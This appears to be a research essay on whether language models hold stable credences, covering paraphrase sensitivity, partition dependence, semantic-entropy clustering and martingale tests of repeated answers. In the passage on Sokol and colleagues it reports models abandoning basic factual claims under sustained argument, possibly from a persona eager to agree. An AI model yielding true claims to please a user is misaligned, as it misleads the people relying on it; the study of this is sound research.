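"Was she born in France?" and "Is France the country she was born in?" have the same two complete answers, so they express the same partition. Suppose a model gives France 0.60 after one wording and 0.45 after the other. Partition-dependent credence can't explain the difference, because the partition hasn't changed. A support function can't explain it either, since it assigns weights to events, not sentences. On a best-guess theory, full belief depends only on the partition and the credences, so rewording the question shouldn't change it either.

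Keeling and Street object to formulas that turn token probabilities into credences. Models can give different probabilities of assent after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", even though both questions ask about the same proposition. A formula based on either wording therefore favours it arbitrarily.

The argument needs true paraphrases, which are harder to write than they seem. The two questions about Sunday's weather that Fox and Rottenstreich used concern the same event, but one wording suggests a partition with two cells and the other a partition with seven. Rewording an open question can also change the partition, since "Where was she born?" may draw the answer "France" and "What was her birthplace?" the answer "Lyon". The best-controlled experiments therefore list the possible answers in the prompt and reword only the rest.

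### Treating each wording as a separate question

A defender of question-relative credences could reply that each wording expresses its own question, even when the wordings divide the possibilities into the same answers. There is some independent reason to distinguish questions more finely than partitions do, since partitions can't separate "The code is a three-digit prime" from a sentence that lists those primes as the possible codes.

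But if every change of wording makes a new question, the theory explains very little. Its predictions come from relations between partitions. Coherent credences give France 0.60 because the country question merges two cells of the city question. Sentences do not merge or split like this, so we could not predict a model's answers to one wording from its answers to another. The defender could accept any probability for France but could not predict it. A model that answered in English and in French would also have two unrelated beliefs about the author's birthplace, even if it drew on the same information for both.

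A more modest reply is that the wording influences which partition the model uses. This reply keeps the relations between partitions, and it is testable if there is evidence, apart from the changed answer, of which question the model was answering.

### What else could change the answer

If the partition is not responsible, there are at least four other explanations, and they make different predictions.

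| Explanation | The same wording, asked again | A new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers vary about as much as between wordings | No difference remains after averaging |
| Fragmentation | Answers are stable | Answers differ, but those from one fragment fit together |
| Persona | Answers are stable | Answers change when the wording suggests a different speaker |
| No credence | Answers may or may not be stable | Answers change in ways that predict nothing else the model does |

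An experimenter also has to estimate any general tendency of the model to answer "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) does this by varying how a question opens ("Is it true that...", "Does it follow that...") and how it expresses negation.

### How much rewording changes the answers

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turn the argument from paraphrase into a definition. They put all the wordings of a question into one class, $[x]$, and all the wordings of an answer into another, $[y]$. A coherent model's credence is then the probability that $[y]$ is the correct answer to $[x]$:

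$$c([x],[y]) = P\big(A_{[x]} = [y]\big)$$

Here $A_{[x]}$ is whichever answer is correct. On this definition a credence can't depend on the question's wording. If a measured confidence does depend on it, either the readout is faulty or the model has no such credence.

They tested this with factual questions, each worded in two ways. For each wording, they drew 16 answers from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking and calculated the share that gave the most common answer. This share differed by 0.163 on average between the two wordings. The model's stated confidence differed by only 0.025, but it was nearly always close to 1 whether or not the answer was right, so the small difference is not a sign of stability.

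Some of the 0.163 must be noise. If the most common answer has a true share of 0.7, its share in two samples of 16 will differ by about 0.13 on average even when the wording is identical. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise is not the cause, because the differences across six models grew from 0.438 to 0.508 when they increased the samples from 4 to 16, and differences caused by noise should have shrunk. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the most common answer's share tends to come out too high in small samples, especially when the answers are very mixed, and this can hide differences between wordings. Asking the same wording twice would be a better control.

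Matta and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which probably made the differences look larger. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers, and at a temperature of 1 it gives the first a probability of 0.60 under one wording and 0.50 under the other. At 0.5, the softmax formula turns these into 0.69 and 0.50, so the gap almost doubles. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 is the least arbitrary temperature for this purpose because it is usually used in training.

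In nine other models, the average spread across rewordings of a fact ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. Matta and colleagues describe smaller models as more sensitive to rewording, but in their figures for four Llama models, the spread rises from 0.25 at 1 billion parameters to 0.63 at 70 billion. If a small model gives mixed answers to every wording, its answers may have less room to vary from one wording to another.

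*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found less instability. Ordinary paraphrases changed a model's probabilities very little, and real changes in the evidence moved them in the expected direction. The second result rules out a readout that passes the paraphrase test only because it always returns the same number. However, changing the order of the same evidence in the prompt did affect the probabilities. Partitions can't explain effects of order or wording.

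Models seem less stable when there is no plain fact to report. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Claude 3 Opus to write four new versions of each prompt for grading texts. Models given different versions often reached different verdicts. People who compared the prompts in pairs rated them 76 out of 100 on average for requiring the same task, so a few rewordings may have changed the task. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier work on political statements, where some paraphrases reversed a model's answer. Larger models were generally more robust, but none was immune. A reversed answer on a political statement is better evidence that a model lacks a credence than a shift of 0.16 on a factual question is, because training for accuracy does less to settle a model's political answers.

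The wording can also affect whether a model takes a position at all. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), eight models gave almost no opinions of their own when a prompt asked for the expert consensus or the range of existing views. Several took a position more readily when a user made a confident claim than when the user politely asked for their view. This favours the persona explanation, since each wording calls for a different kind of speaker, such as a reference librarian or someone in an argument.

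Rewording a question can change how likely a model is to assent without changing its credence. Suppose a model assents with probability 0.60, dissents with 0.20 and evades the question with 0.20. Under another wording, it assents with 0.30, dissents with 0.10 and evades with 0.60. Assent is now half as likely, but Hofweber and colleagues propose a definition of credence that ignores evasions, and on that definition the credence is 0.75 in both cases.

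### When a new wording makes the model answer another question

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) kept the answer options fixed and varied one expression. In each prompt, a user said something like "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The correct answer was always "Yes", whether or not X was true. They used 500 true and 500 false statements and tested "believe" and 17 other expressions, such as "am certain", "vaguely remember" and "seriously doubt". Ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered all 18,000 prompts.

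With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap rose to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain", but with "seriously doubt" models did 14 points better on false statements. Changing the order of the options did not remove the effect. In the five largest models, accuracy on false statements stayed at 73% or more when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

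These expressions are not paraphrases of one another, and the prompts ask about the user's beliefs instead of the model's. The experiment is still relevant because a model that answered the question as written would say "Yes" every time. According to Nguyen and Salim, the models often answered whether X was true instead. This also explains the reversal, since a model that checks the facts is less likely to confirm that someone doubts a true statement than a false one.

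The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In a sample of reasoning texts, about 43% mainly checked whether X was true. On false statements, those texts led to the correct answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. To test whether the fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table gives accuracy on false statements.

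| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

They also reduced how much the models attended to X while generating the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false statements from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether X was true, accuracy on the same statements fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not just become more likely to output "Yes". The other nine models showed little or no clear benefit.

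The modest reply requires this kind of evidence. The reasoning texts and the instructions show, independently of the final answers, that the wording changed which question the models addressed. Printing the same options therefore does not guarantee the same partition, since "Yes" can answer more than one question.

The errors count against the no-credence explanation, at least for the statements in this test. If a model could not distinguish true statements from false ones, we would not expect it to treat them differently. Noise can't explain the errors either, because they go in a predictable direction.

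### One number behind sixteen prompts

Smolin and Wilder varied much more than the wording, and their results are the best evidence for a stable credence on a fixed partition. Three of the sixteen prompts for each case asked for an assessment: a probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. The other twelve asked for the same kind of decision in three formats, each at four levels of risk:

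- One format stated a threshold, for example that the model should recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%.
- Another gave the costs of mistakes, for example that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one.
- The third offered a bet, for example one that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise.

These examples all call for "yes" when the probability is above 20%. A bet that gains $r$ points with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 1 has a positive expected value when $pr > 1-p$, or $p > 1/(r+1)$. Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

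Let $z$ be the hidden number for a case, and let $q_j$ be the probability that the model says "yes" to decision $j$. They assume that

$$\ln\frac{q_j}{1-q_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The monotonicity constraint requires $\beta_j$ to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. A larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper, and $\alpha_j$ sets where it happens. If $\beta_j = 2$ and the switch is at 20%, the model says "yes" with probability 0.16 when $z$ is 0.10, 0.50 when $z$ is 0.20, and 0.88 when $z$ is 0.40. The stated probability varies around $z$. Once $z$ is fixed, the outputs are independent, so any correlation between them must come from $z$.

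Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from one set of cases and tested them on another. In each test case they inferred $z$ from the three assessments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the assessments. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. When Smolin and Wilder left out a whole format or domain while estimating the constants, the predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80%. Predictions for the weaker models lost more accuracy on these harder tests.

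The format also affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another format. This difference mostly disappeared in the strongest models. It could reflect risk aversion, which is compatible with coherent credences. In every format, "yes" became more likely as the same hidden number rose. A bias in how the models turn one credence into decisions explains these results better than separate fragments do.

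Smolin and Wilder tested directly for fragmentation. If a language model used one set of credences for estimates and another for bets, two hidden numbers per case should predict its outputs better than one. They fitted a statistical model with two numbers per case to all 27 combinations of language model and domain, and the predictions hardly changed. More flexible curves did not improve the predictions either. This is good evidence against fragments that correspond to types of task, but the test would miss fragments that became active unpredictably, because their effects would look like noise.

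We can also use the constants to test a paraphrase for bias. A wording that lowers the log-odds of "yes" by the same amount for every proposition changes only $\alpha_j$. Suppose a new wording lowers the probability of "yes" for the France proposition from 0.60 to 0.45, a drop of about 0.61 in log-odds. If this is a general bias, the wording should also lower a proposition at 0.90 to about 0.83. A defender of the single-credence view can accept that result, but would have trouble with a wording that raised the probability of some propositions and lowered that of others.

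All sixteen prompts use the same partition of the patient's possible conditions. One prompt has five ranges, but these divide up the possible estimates.

The Werewolf games could show whether the credence stays the same after such a change. In one of them, the model answers from the position of a player called Alex, who knows that two of the six other surviving players are werewolves. "Which two players are the werewolves?" has 15 possible answers, and Jamie is a werewolf in five of them. The probabilities of those five answers should add up to the probability the model gives when asked only whether Jamie is a werewolf. If the model is asked about each of the six players in a separate conversation, the six probabilities should add up to 2.

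### Credences that form during reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may reach different conclusions on different runs. To test this, Smolin and Wilder asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about a case without committing to a number, and saved five such texts for each of 30 cases per domain. They then had the model state a probability five times, starting from each text.

Answers from the same reasoning text tended to be closer to each other than answers from different texts, which suggests that the reasoning made a difference. The choice of text typically accounted for about half of the variation within a case. In a second experiment, all sixteen questions followed each reasoning text. Answers from the same text predicted each other better than answers from different texts did, but answers from different texts still had some predictive power.

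Part of the apparent noise in the final answer comes from differences of opinion that arise during the reasoning and then affect everything the model does in that conversation. The credence therefore belongs partly to the trained model and partly to the run. This resembles fragmentation, but chance decides which opinion the model forms, even when the prompt is identical. Researchers who run a paraphrase experiment on a reasoning model need to run each wording several times, or they may mistake a difference between two lines of reasoning for an effect of the wording. Potash's method of separating persistent incoherence from variation between wordings has a similar purpose.

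### From stable answers to credences

Whether stable answers are enough for belief is a philosophical question. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) formulate interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that having beliefs and desires in this sense doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence, so even very simple creatures may have them.

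On this view, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence that the best models have beliefs. Instability under rewording is evidence against this, because each unexpected change makes the hypothesis that a model has beliefs a worse predictor. However, the phrase "well enough" is vague. Smolin and Wilder's constraint is weaker than rationality, because a model can satisfy it and still use the wrong threshold for a bet. They present belief as a useful description and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models believe anything.

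Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare interpretationism with representationalism, which also requires suitable internal states. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as actions in pursuit of goals.

Keeling and Street defend three claims, and the experiments affect each differently. The first is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. One reason Keeling and Street give is that many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and a model that merely imitated a well-calibrated person would not satisfy them. Smolin and Wilder are an exception, because they leave open whether models literally have credences.

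The second claim is that models plausibly have credences, understood as causes of behaviour, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number that predicts thirteen decisions, which makes such a cause more likely. But they inferred it from outputs and did not look for it inside the model.

Of Keeling and Street's claims, the new evidence most weakens the third, that the usual readouts may fail to track credences even if models have them. They object that any single stated probability is partly a matter of chance, but Smolin and Wilder treat each report as a noisy measurement and check it against decisions. Keeling and Street also mention that sampling across many wordings might solve the paraphrase problem, but they want an independent reason to think the results would reflect credences. Successfully predicting other behaviour is such a reason, at least for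 capable models on yes-or-no questions.

Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that a prediction about text measures the strength of a belief, and this matters when a question is paraphrased. If "Is it true that..." often introduces rumours in the training text, a good predictor of text should assign "no" a higher probability after that wording, whatever the facts. Yet their own definition of credence relies on a single wording, "Is it the case that *p*?".

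Their definition allows for some incoherence. If a model's credences in *p* and not-*p* don't add up to 1, they can call the model irrational, because each proposition still has one credence. They can't say this when two wordings of *p* produce different credences, because one proposition would then have two. They have to either stipulate that their wording is the right one or average over several wordings. Averaging suits their purpose better, because "Is it the case that" is no better a guide to belief than "Is it true that".

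Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, propose a weaker reading of stable behaviour. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, that each scored low, medium or high on four attributes. They used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, varying the order of the attributes and options. The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. But the attribute that the models said had mattered most was the one with the greatest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time.

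Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief": a model behaves as if it had certain priorities but can report them only imperfectly. The finding is evidence that noise does not fully explain the choices. It is less relevant to credences, because the weights measure how much safety or effectiveness influences a model's choices, not the probability it assigns to anything. The estimates of influence may also be wrong in some cases, so the 61% may reflect errors in them as well as in the models' reports.

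Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, are more sceptical. They argued with models about basic claims in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics, and most models eventually abandoned claims that people would hardly ever give up. Recent models resisted for longer but also gave way. Sokol and colleagues conclude that current models lack the core beliefs that support a human view of the world. But unlike a paraphrase, a conversation full of objections adds text that the model may treat as evidence or as a reason to be agreeable, so a compliant persona would explain the result as well as an absence of belief would. Asking the model to bet on the same claim in the middle of the argument, without telling it what the user wants to hear, could help to separate these explanations.

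## Sampled answers and the choice of clusters

An open question has no list of options to divide the model's answers into cells. Suppose a researcher asks "Where was she born?" a hundred times and gets "Berlin" 40 times, "Lyon" 25 times, "Paris" 20 times and "In Paris" 15 times. Lyon comes second if the researcher counts each string separately, but Paris comes second, with 35, if the researcher counts "Paris" and "In Paris" as the same answer.

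In 2021 Ari Holtzman and colleagues called this problem surface-form competition. In one example, a model must choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is not an option. Holtzman's group divided each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt. This removes the advantage of common phrases, but it does not add together the probabilities of paraphrases.

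### From strings to meanings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed adding them together. Their measure, semantic entropy, works as follows:

1. The researcher samples several answers to a question, usually ten.
2. A smaller language model, trained to detect entailment, reads the answers in pairs, each with the question in front of it. Two answers count as equivalent only if each implies the other.
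3. The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing cluster. An answer joins a cluster if the two are equivalent, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. If the model's provider does not disclose these, the researcher can use the cluster's share of the answers, as Farquhar and colleagues did in 2024.
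5. The entropy of the clusters measures how spread out the meanings are:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

The entropy over meanings is 0 bits if all the answers mean the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely meanings. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits if these are treated as three answers and 0.47 bits if the first two are merged.

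In tests on the largest version of OPT, a family of language models from 2022, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one 83% of the time on trivia questions and 77% of the time on questions about a passage. With the number of clusters as the measure instead, the figures were 79% and 66%.

Ignoring the wording of sampled answers seems to lose little information about whether an answer is correct. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict correctness. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a classifier using features of the sampled meanings ranked a right answer above a wrong one 87.1% of the time. Adding features of the token probabilities raised this to only 88.4%.

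### One distribution, several entropies

The measurer chooses how to partition the answers into clusters. Liang and colleagues point out that the rule for when two answers mean the same thing comes from outside the model. In the birthplace example, the entropy is 1.56 bits if the rule distinguishes cities and 0.97 bits if it distinguishes only countries.

The chain rule for entropy accounts for the difference:

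$$H(\text{city}) = H(\text{country}) + \sum_{k} P(k)\,H(\text{city} \mid k)$$

Here $k$ runs over the countries. Within France, Paris has a probability of 0.58 and Lyon 0.42, which gives an entropy of 0.98 bits. France comes up 60% of the time, so it contributes 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.59 bits. Germany contributes nothing because it has only one city in the example.

Even with a single coherent distribution, entropy depends on how finely the answers are grouped, so this dependence is no evidence for partition-dependent credence. Regrouping one set of samples could never provide such evidence, because when cities are grouped by country, the probability of France is by definition the sum of the probabilities of its cities. The experiments with merged answer options differ because the model had to answer a new question.

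A real test would ask the country question separately and compare France's share on the two questions. Distinguishing 0.53 from 0.60 by two standard errors takes about 400 answers to each question. Entropy is the wrong measure to compare because it barely changes, from 1.00 bits when France has 0.53 to 0.97 bits when France has 0.60, and it would still be 0.97 bits if France and Germany swapped probabilities.

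The temperature can also make coherent credences look incoherent. Suppose a model's probabilities are coherent at a temperature of 1 and every answer is a single token. At 0.5, the softmax formula squares each probability and rescales the results. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors best at this temperature.

| Temperature | France's share, adding up the city answers | France's share, asking for the country |
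|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the familiar case of a best guess that changes with the question. Sampling at a temperature of 1 does not fully solve the problem, because training may already have sharpened the model's distribution towards its most likely answers, as a low temperature does. A researcher who finds a mismatch between the two questions should first check whether this sharpening explains it.

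Kuhn and colleagues' original estimate introduces another distortion because it averages $-\log p(c)$ over the clusters with equal weight. If three clusters have probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, merging the first two reduces the true entropy from 1.12 to 0.14 bits but raises this estimate from 2.57 to 2.84. The version based on each cluster's share of the answers does not have this problem.

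### What counts as the same answer

Different clusters of answers can cover some of the same possibilities. Suppose the model says "Berlin" 40 times, "Paris" 35 times, "France" 15 times and "Lyon" 10 times. "Paris" implies "France" but not the reverse, so two-way entailment puts them in different clusters. The entropy over these four clusters is 1.80 bits, higher than for either the city question or the country question. "Paris" and "France" can both be true, so the four clusters are not the complete answers to any question.

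*Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that requiring entailment in both directions creates too many clusters when one answer just adds detail. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of mammals, which the rule separates because one of them adds "like humans and dogs". But if entailment were required in only one direction, "France" would match both "Paris" and "Lyon", two answers that contradict each other.

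Equivalence of meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues rely on this when they compare a new answer with only one member of each cluster. But a classifier's outputs need not be transitive. It might equate "Lyon" with "the Lyon area", and "the Lyon area" with "Villeurbanne" (a suburb), but not "Lyon" with "Villeurbanne". All three answers form one cluster if "the Lyon area" comes first, but "Villeurbanne" gets its own cluster if "Lyon" comes first. The entropy of the same answers therefore depends on their order.

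*HEDGE* (2025) removes the effect of order by merging all answers that are connected by a chain of equivalences. "Lyon" and "Villeurbanne" then always end up in the same cluster, even though the classifier labeled them as different. Greedy grouping is still in use, for example in *SENECA* (2026).

When Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment model against human labels, it agreed on 92.7% of trivia answers and 95.5% of answers about passages. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, looked for cases where such models fail. They collected 1,000 pairs of answers for each of four tests and measured the average similarity that common methods assigned to the pairs.

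| Method | Pairs of answers | Should they match? | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | The same sentence with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 |
| The language model's internal states | Contradictory answers with the same ending | No | 0.87 |
| Entailment model | A short and a long correct answer | Yes | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | A full sentence and the bare answer | Yes | 0.27 |

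A sentence encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share a subject, so an encoder tends to group them as one answer, which makes the language model look too certain. The entailment model instead separates answers that mean the same thing, which makes the language model look too uncertain.

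Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to detect whether two answers to a question state the same fact. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had another model mark each one right or wrong. The training moved the right answers to a question closer together and the wrong ones away from them. The new encoder improved existing uncertainty measures in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best combination ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the strongest earlier method.

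This clearly improves error detection, but the encoder's partition now comes instead from the answer key and how answers are marked against it. Training treats "Paris" and "Lyon" as the same fact if the key is "France" and the marker accepts any French city, but as different facts if the key is "Paris". Training also provides no information about whether two wrong answers agree.

### Thresholds

Methods that cluster embeddings need a rule for how close two answers must be. HEDGE tunes its threshold to separate right from wrong answers as well as possible. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, tune two settings the same way for each combination of model and dataset. One limits how spread out a cluster can be, and the other determines when to stop adding clusters. The best limits were strict for Falcon-7B-Instruct and looser for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

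Tuning the clustering threshold for each model is reasonable if the aim is to catch mistakes. But comparing the resulting entropies as measures of what the models believe would be a mistake. If a looser threshold merges Paris and Lyon for one model and a stricter one separates them for another, the second model will have the higher entropy even if both give identical answers.

Raveendran and colleagues' search also starts at two clusters unless all the embeddings are practically identical. If nine sampled answers are "Paris" and one is "It's Paris", the method can therefore indicate disagreement where there is none.

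*Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) treats the judge's verdicts as noisy evidence about the true meanings and tries to estimate the entropy of those meanings. This method could correct for a judge that sometimes misses a paraphrase. It cannot determine whether answers should be grouped by city or by country, because the calculation assumes there is already a fact about which answers are equivalent.

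### Meanings that the sample misses

Ten answers may miss some of the meanings a model would produce, so entropy calculated from the observed shares tends to be too low, especially for fine partitions. In the birthplace example, estimates from ten answers average about 1.40 bits for the city question and 0.89 for the country question. The gap shrinks from 0.59 to 0.51 bits, although the distribution is coherent.

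McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If $n$ answers contain $k$ meanings, and $f_1$ of these occur only once, the estimated total number of meanings is

$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

Suppose ten answers include Berlin five times, Paris three times, and Lyon and Nice once each. Then $k = 4$, $f_1 = 2$, and the estimate is 40/8 = 5, so one meaning is probably missing. McCabe and colleagues calculate a second estimate from graded similarities between the answers and normally use the larger of the two.

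They tested five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using the semantic entropy of 100 answers as the reference. Their correction reduced the error of the ten-answer estimate in every case. For Gemma-3-12B, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69 on biomedical questions, many of which have several right answers. It fell only from 0.09 to 0.06 on questions that mostly have one right answer.

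The corrected number of meanings also predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. But McCabe and colleagues kept the clusters fixed, so their correction applies to whatever partition the judge produced. They note that splitting paraphrases into separate clusters can raise the estimated entropy while the small sample lowers it. An estimate may therefore be close to the right value only because the two errors cancel.

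### Graded similarity instead of clusters

Kernel methods do not sort the answers into clusters at all. Alexander Nikitin and colleagues introduced the best-known one, kernel language entropy, in 2024. The software connects the answers in a graph, with stronger links between answers that are closer in meaning, and lets similarity spread along the links like heat. This produces a table of similarities, the kernel. After scaling, its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and take the place of the cluster probabilities:

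$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i$$

If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers form non-overlapping groups, the eigenvalues are the cluster probabilities. With intermediate values, related answers count as partly the same. The table gives the entropy for the birthplace example when Berlin has no similarity to the French cities and the similarity between Paris and Lyon varies.

| Similarity of Paris and Lyon | Entropy (bits) |
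|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.97 |

The first row is the city question and the last is the country question. A kernel therefore avoids a sharp choice between them, but the measurer still has to choose how similar the cities are. McCabe and colleagues found that kernel language entropy was among the best methods for detecting wrong answers, though it adds settings of its own. Its more basic limitation as a measure of credence is that it gives one number for the spread of the answers and no probability for France, so additivity can't be checked.

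Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, keep the clusters but let each answer belong partly to several of them. They calculate $(1 + \text{similarity})/2$ for each cluster and rescale the results so they add up to 1. In their example, a model gives Australia's capital as Sydney nine times and Canberra once, and the two clusters get weights of 0.87 and 0.13.

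The weights depend heavily on the encoder. This formula gives 0.87 and 0.13 only if the embeddings of the two answers point in nearly opposite directions, with a similarity of about −0.92. With a similarity of 0.91, which Hoche and colleagues measured for contradictory answers, the weights would be 0.51 and 0.49. The model would look almost completely undecided even though it gave the same answer nine times out of ten. The weights are therefore not the probabilities of Sydney and Canberra, though they may still be useful in a warning system.

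### Questions with more than one reading

A model may also give different answers because it does not know what the user is asking. Suppose a user asks where "she" was born, and "she" could be either of two authors, one born in Berlin and the other in Paris. A model that is certain of both birthplaces but guesses which author the user means will answer "Berlin" half the time and "Paris" half the time. A model that knows which author the user means, but has no idea which of the two cities is right, will do the same. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but only the second model is uncertain about someone's birthplace.

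Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate the two. For a single model with answers $Y$ and possible readings $Z$, their calculation reduces to

$$H(Y) = I(Y;Z) + H(Y \mid Z)$$

The first term, specification uncertainty, is how much learning the intended reading would reduce the entropy on average. The second, residual uncertainty, is the entropy that would remain. In the example, the first model has 1 bit of specification uncertainty and the second has 1 bit of residual uncertainty. With several models, a third term measures how much they disagree.

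Vashurin and colleagues used two sets of questions. One had 1,000 questions, each paired with an intact passage and a copy from which they had deleted the key information. The other had 1,141 ambiguous trivia questions and 830 unambiguous ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each case, and groups of smaller models answered both the original and the clarified versions. The table shows how well three measures detected underspecified questions, and wrong answers to well-specified ones, for a group of models based on Gemma E2B. A score of 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

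| Measure | Underspecified: passages | Underspecified: trivia | Wrong answers: passages | Wrong answers: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Residual uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Total, without clarifications | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

On the trivia questions, ordinary entropy could not distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. It was slightly better than residual uncertainty at detecting wrong answers, so splitting the uncertainty helps mainly with deciding whether to ask the user for clarification.

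The result calls for caution in measuring credence with open questions, because the share of "Berlin" answers may be an average over several readings of the question. In that case, it is not the model's credence in any one proposition. The method is limited because another model generates the possible readings of what a user might mean, and the sampled answers may not reflect the same readings. Vashurin and colleagues also assume that a clarification leaves the set of possible answers unchanged, which suits uncertainty about who "she" is better than uncertainty about whether "where" calls for a city or a country.

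### Do the frequencies express a credence?

Even with a clear question and perfect clusters, the frequency of an answer need not be a degree of belief. Someone who is 60% confident that the author was born in France and wants to be right as often as possible will say "France" every time. The frequency matches the credence only if the model varies its answers in proportion to its confidence.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether repeated answers behave as if one stable belief lay behind them. Instead of sampling in separate conversations, they told a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in view. Before each answer, they read off the exact probability of every option. Let $\theta_n$ be these probabilities after $n$ answers, $A_1$ to $A_n$. The sequence is a martingale if

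$$E[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \ldots, A_n] = \theta_n$$

for every number $k$ of further answers. The probabilities may change from one answer to the next, but not in a direction that anyone could predict. Suppose France starts at 0.60, rises to 0.70 if the model says "France" and falls to 0.45 if it says "Germany". The expected value is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.60, so the model passes. If both answers lowered France's probability, it would fail. The idea is that a model's own answers tell it nothing new about the world, so they should not move its opinion in a predictable direction.

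Fabian Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models failed this test on artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers. Kim and colleagues used ordinary questions that require common sense. The average probabilities given by Llama-3.1-8B drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt included five answers the model had given in separate conversations. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which reduced the drift further.

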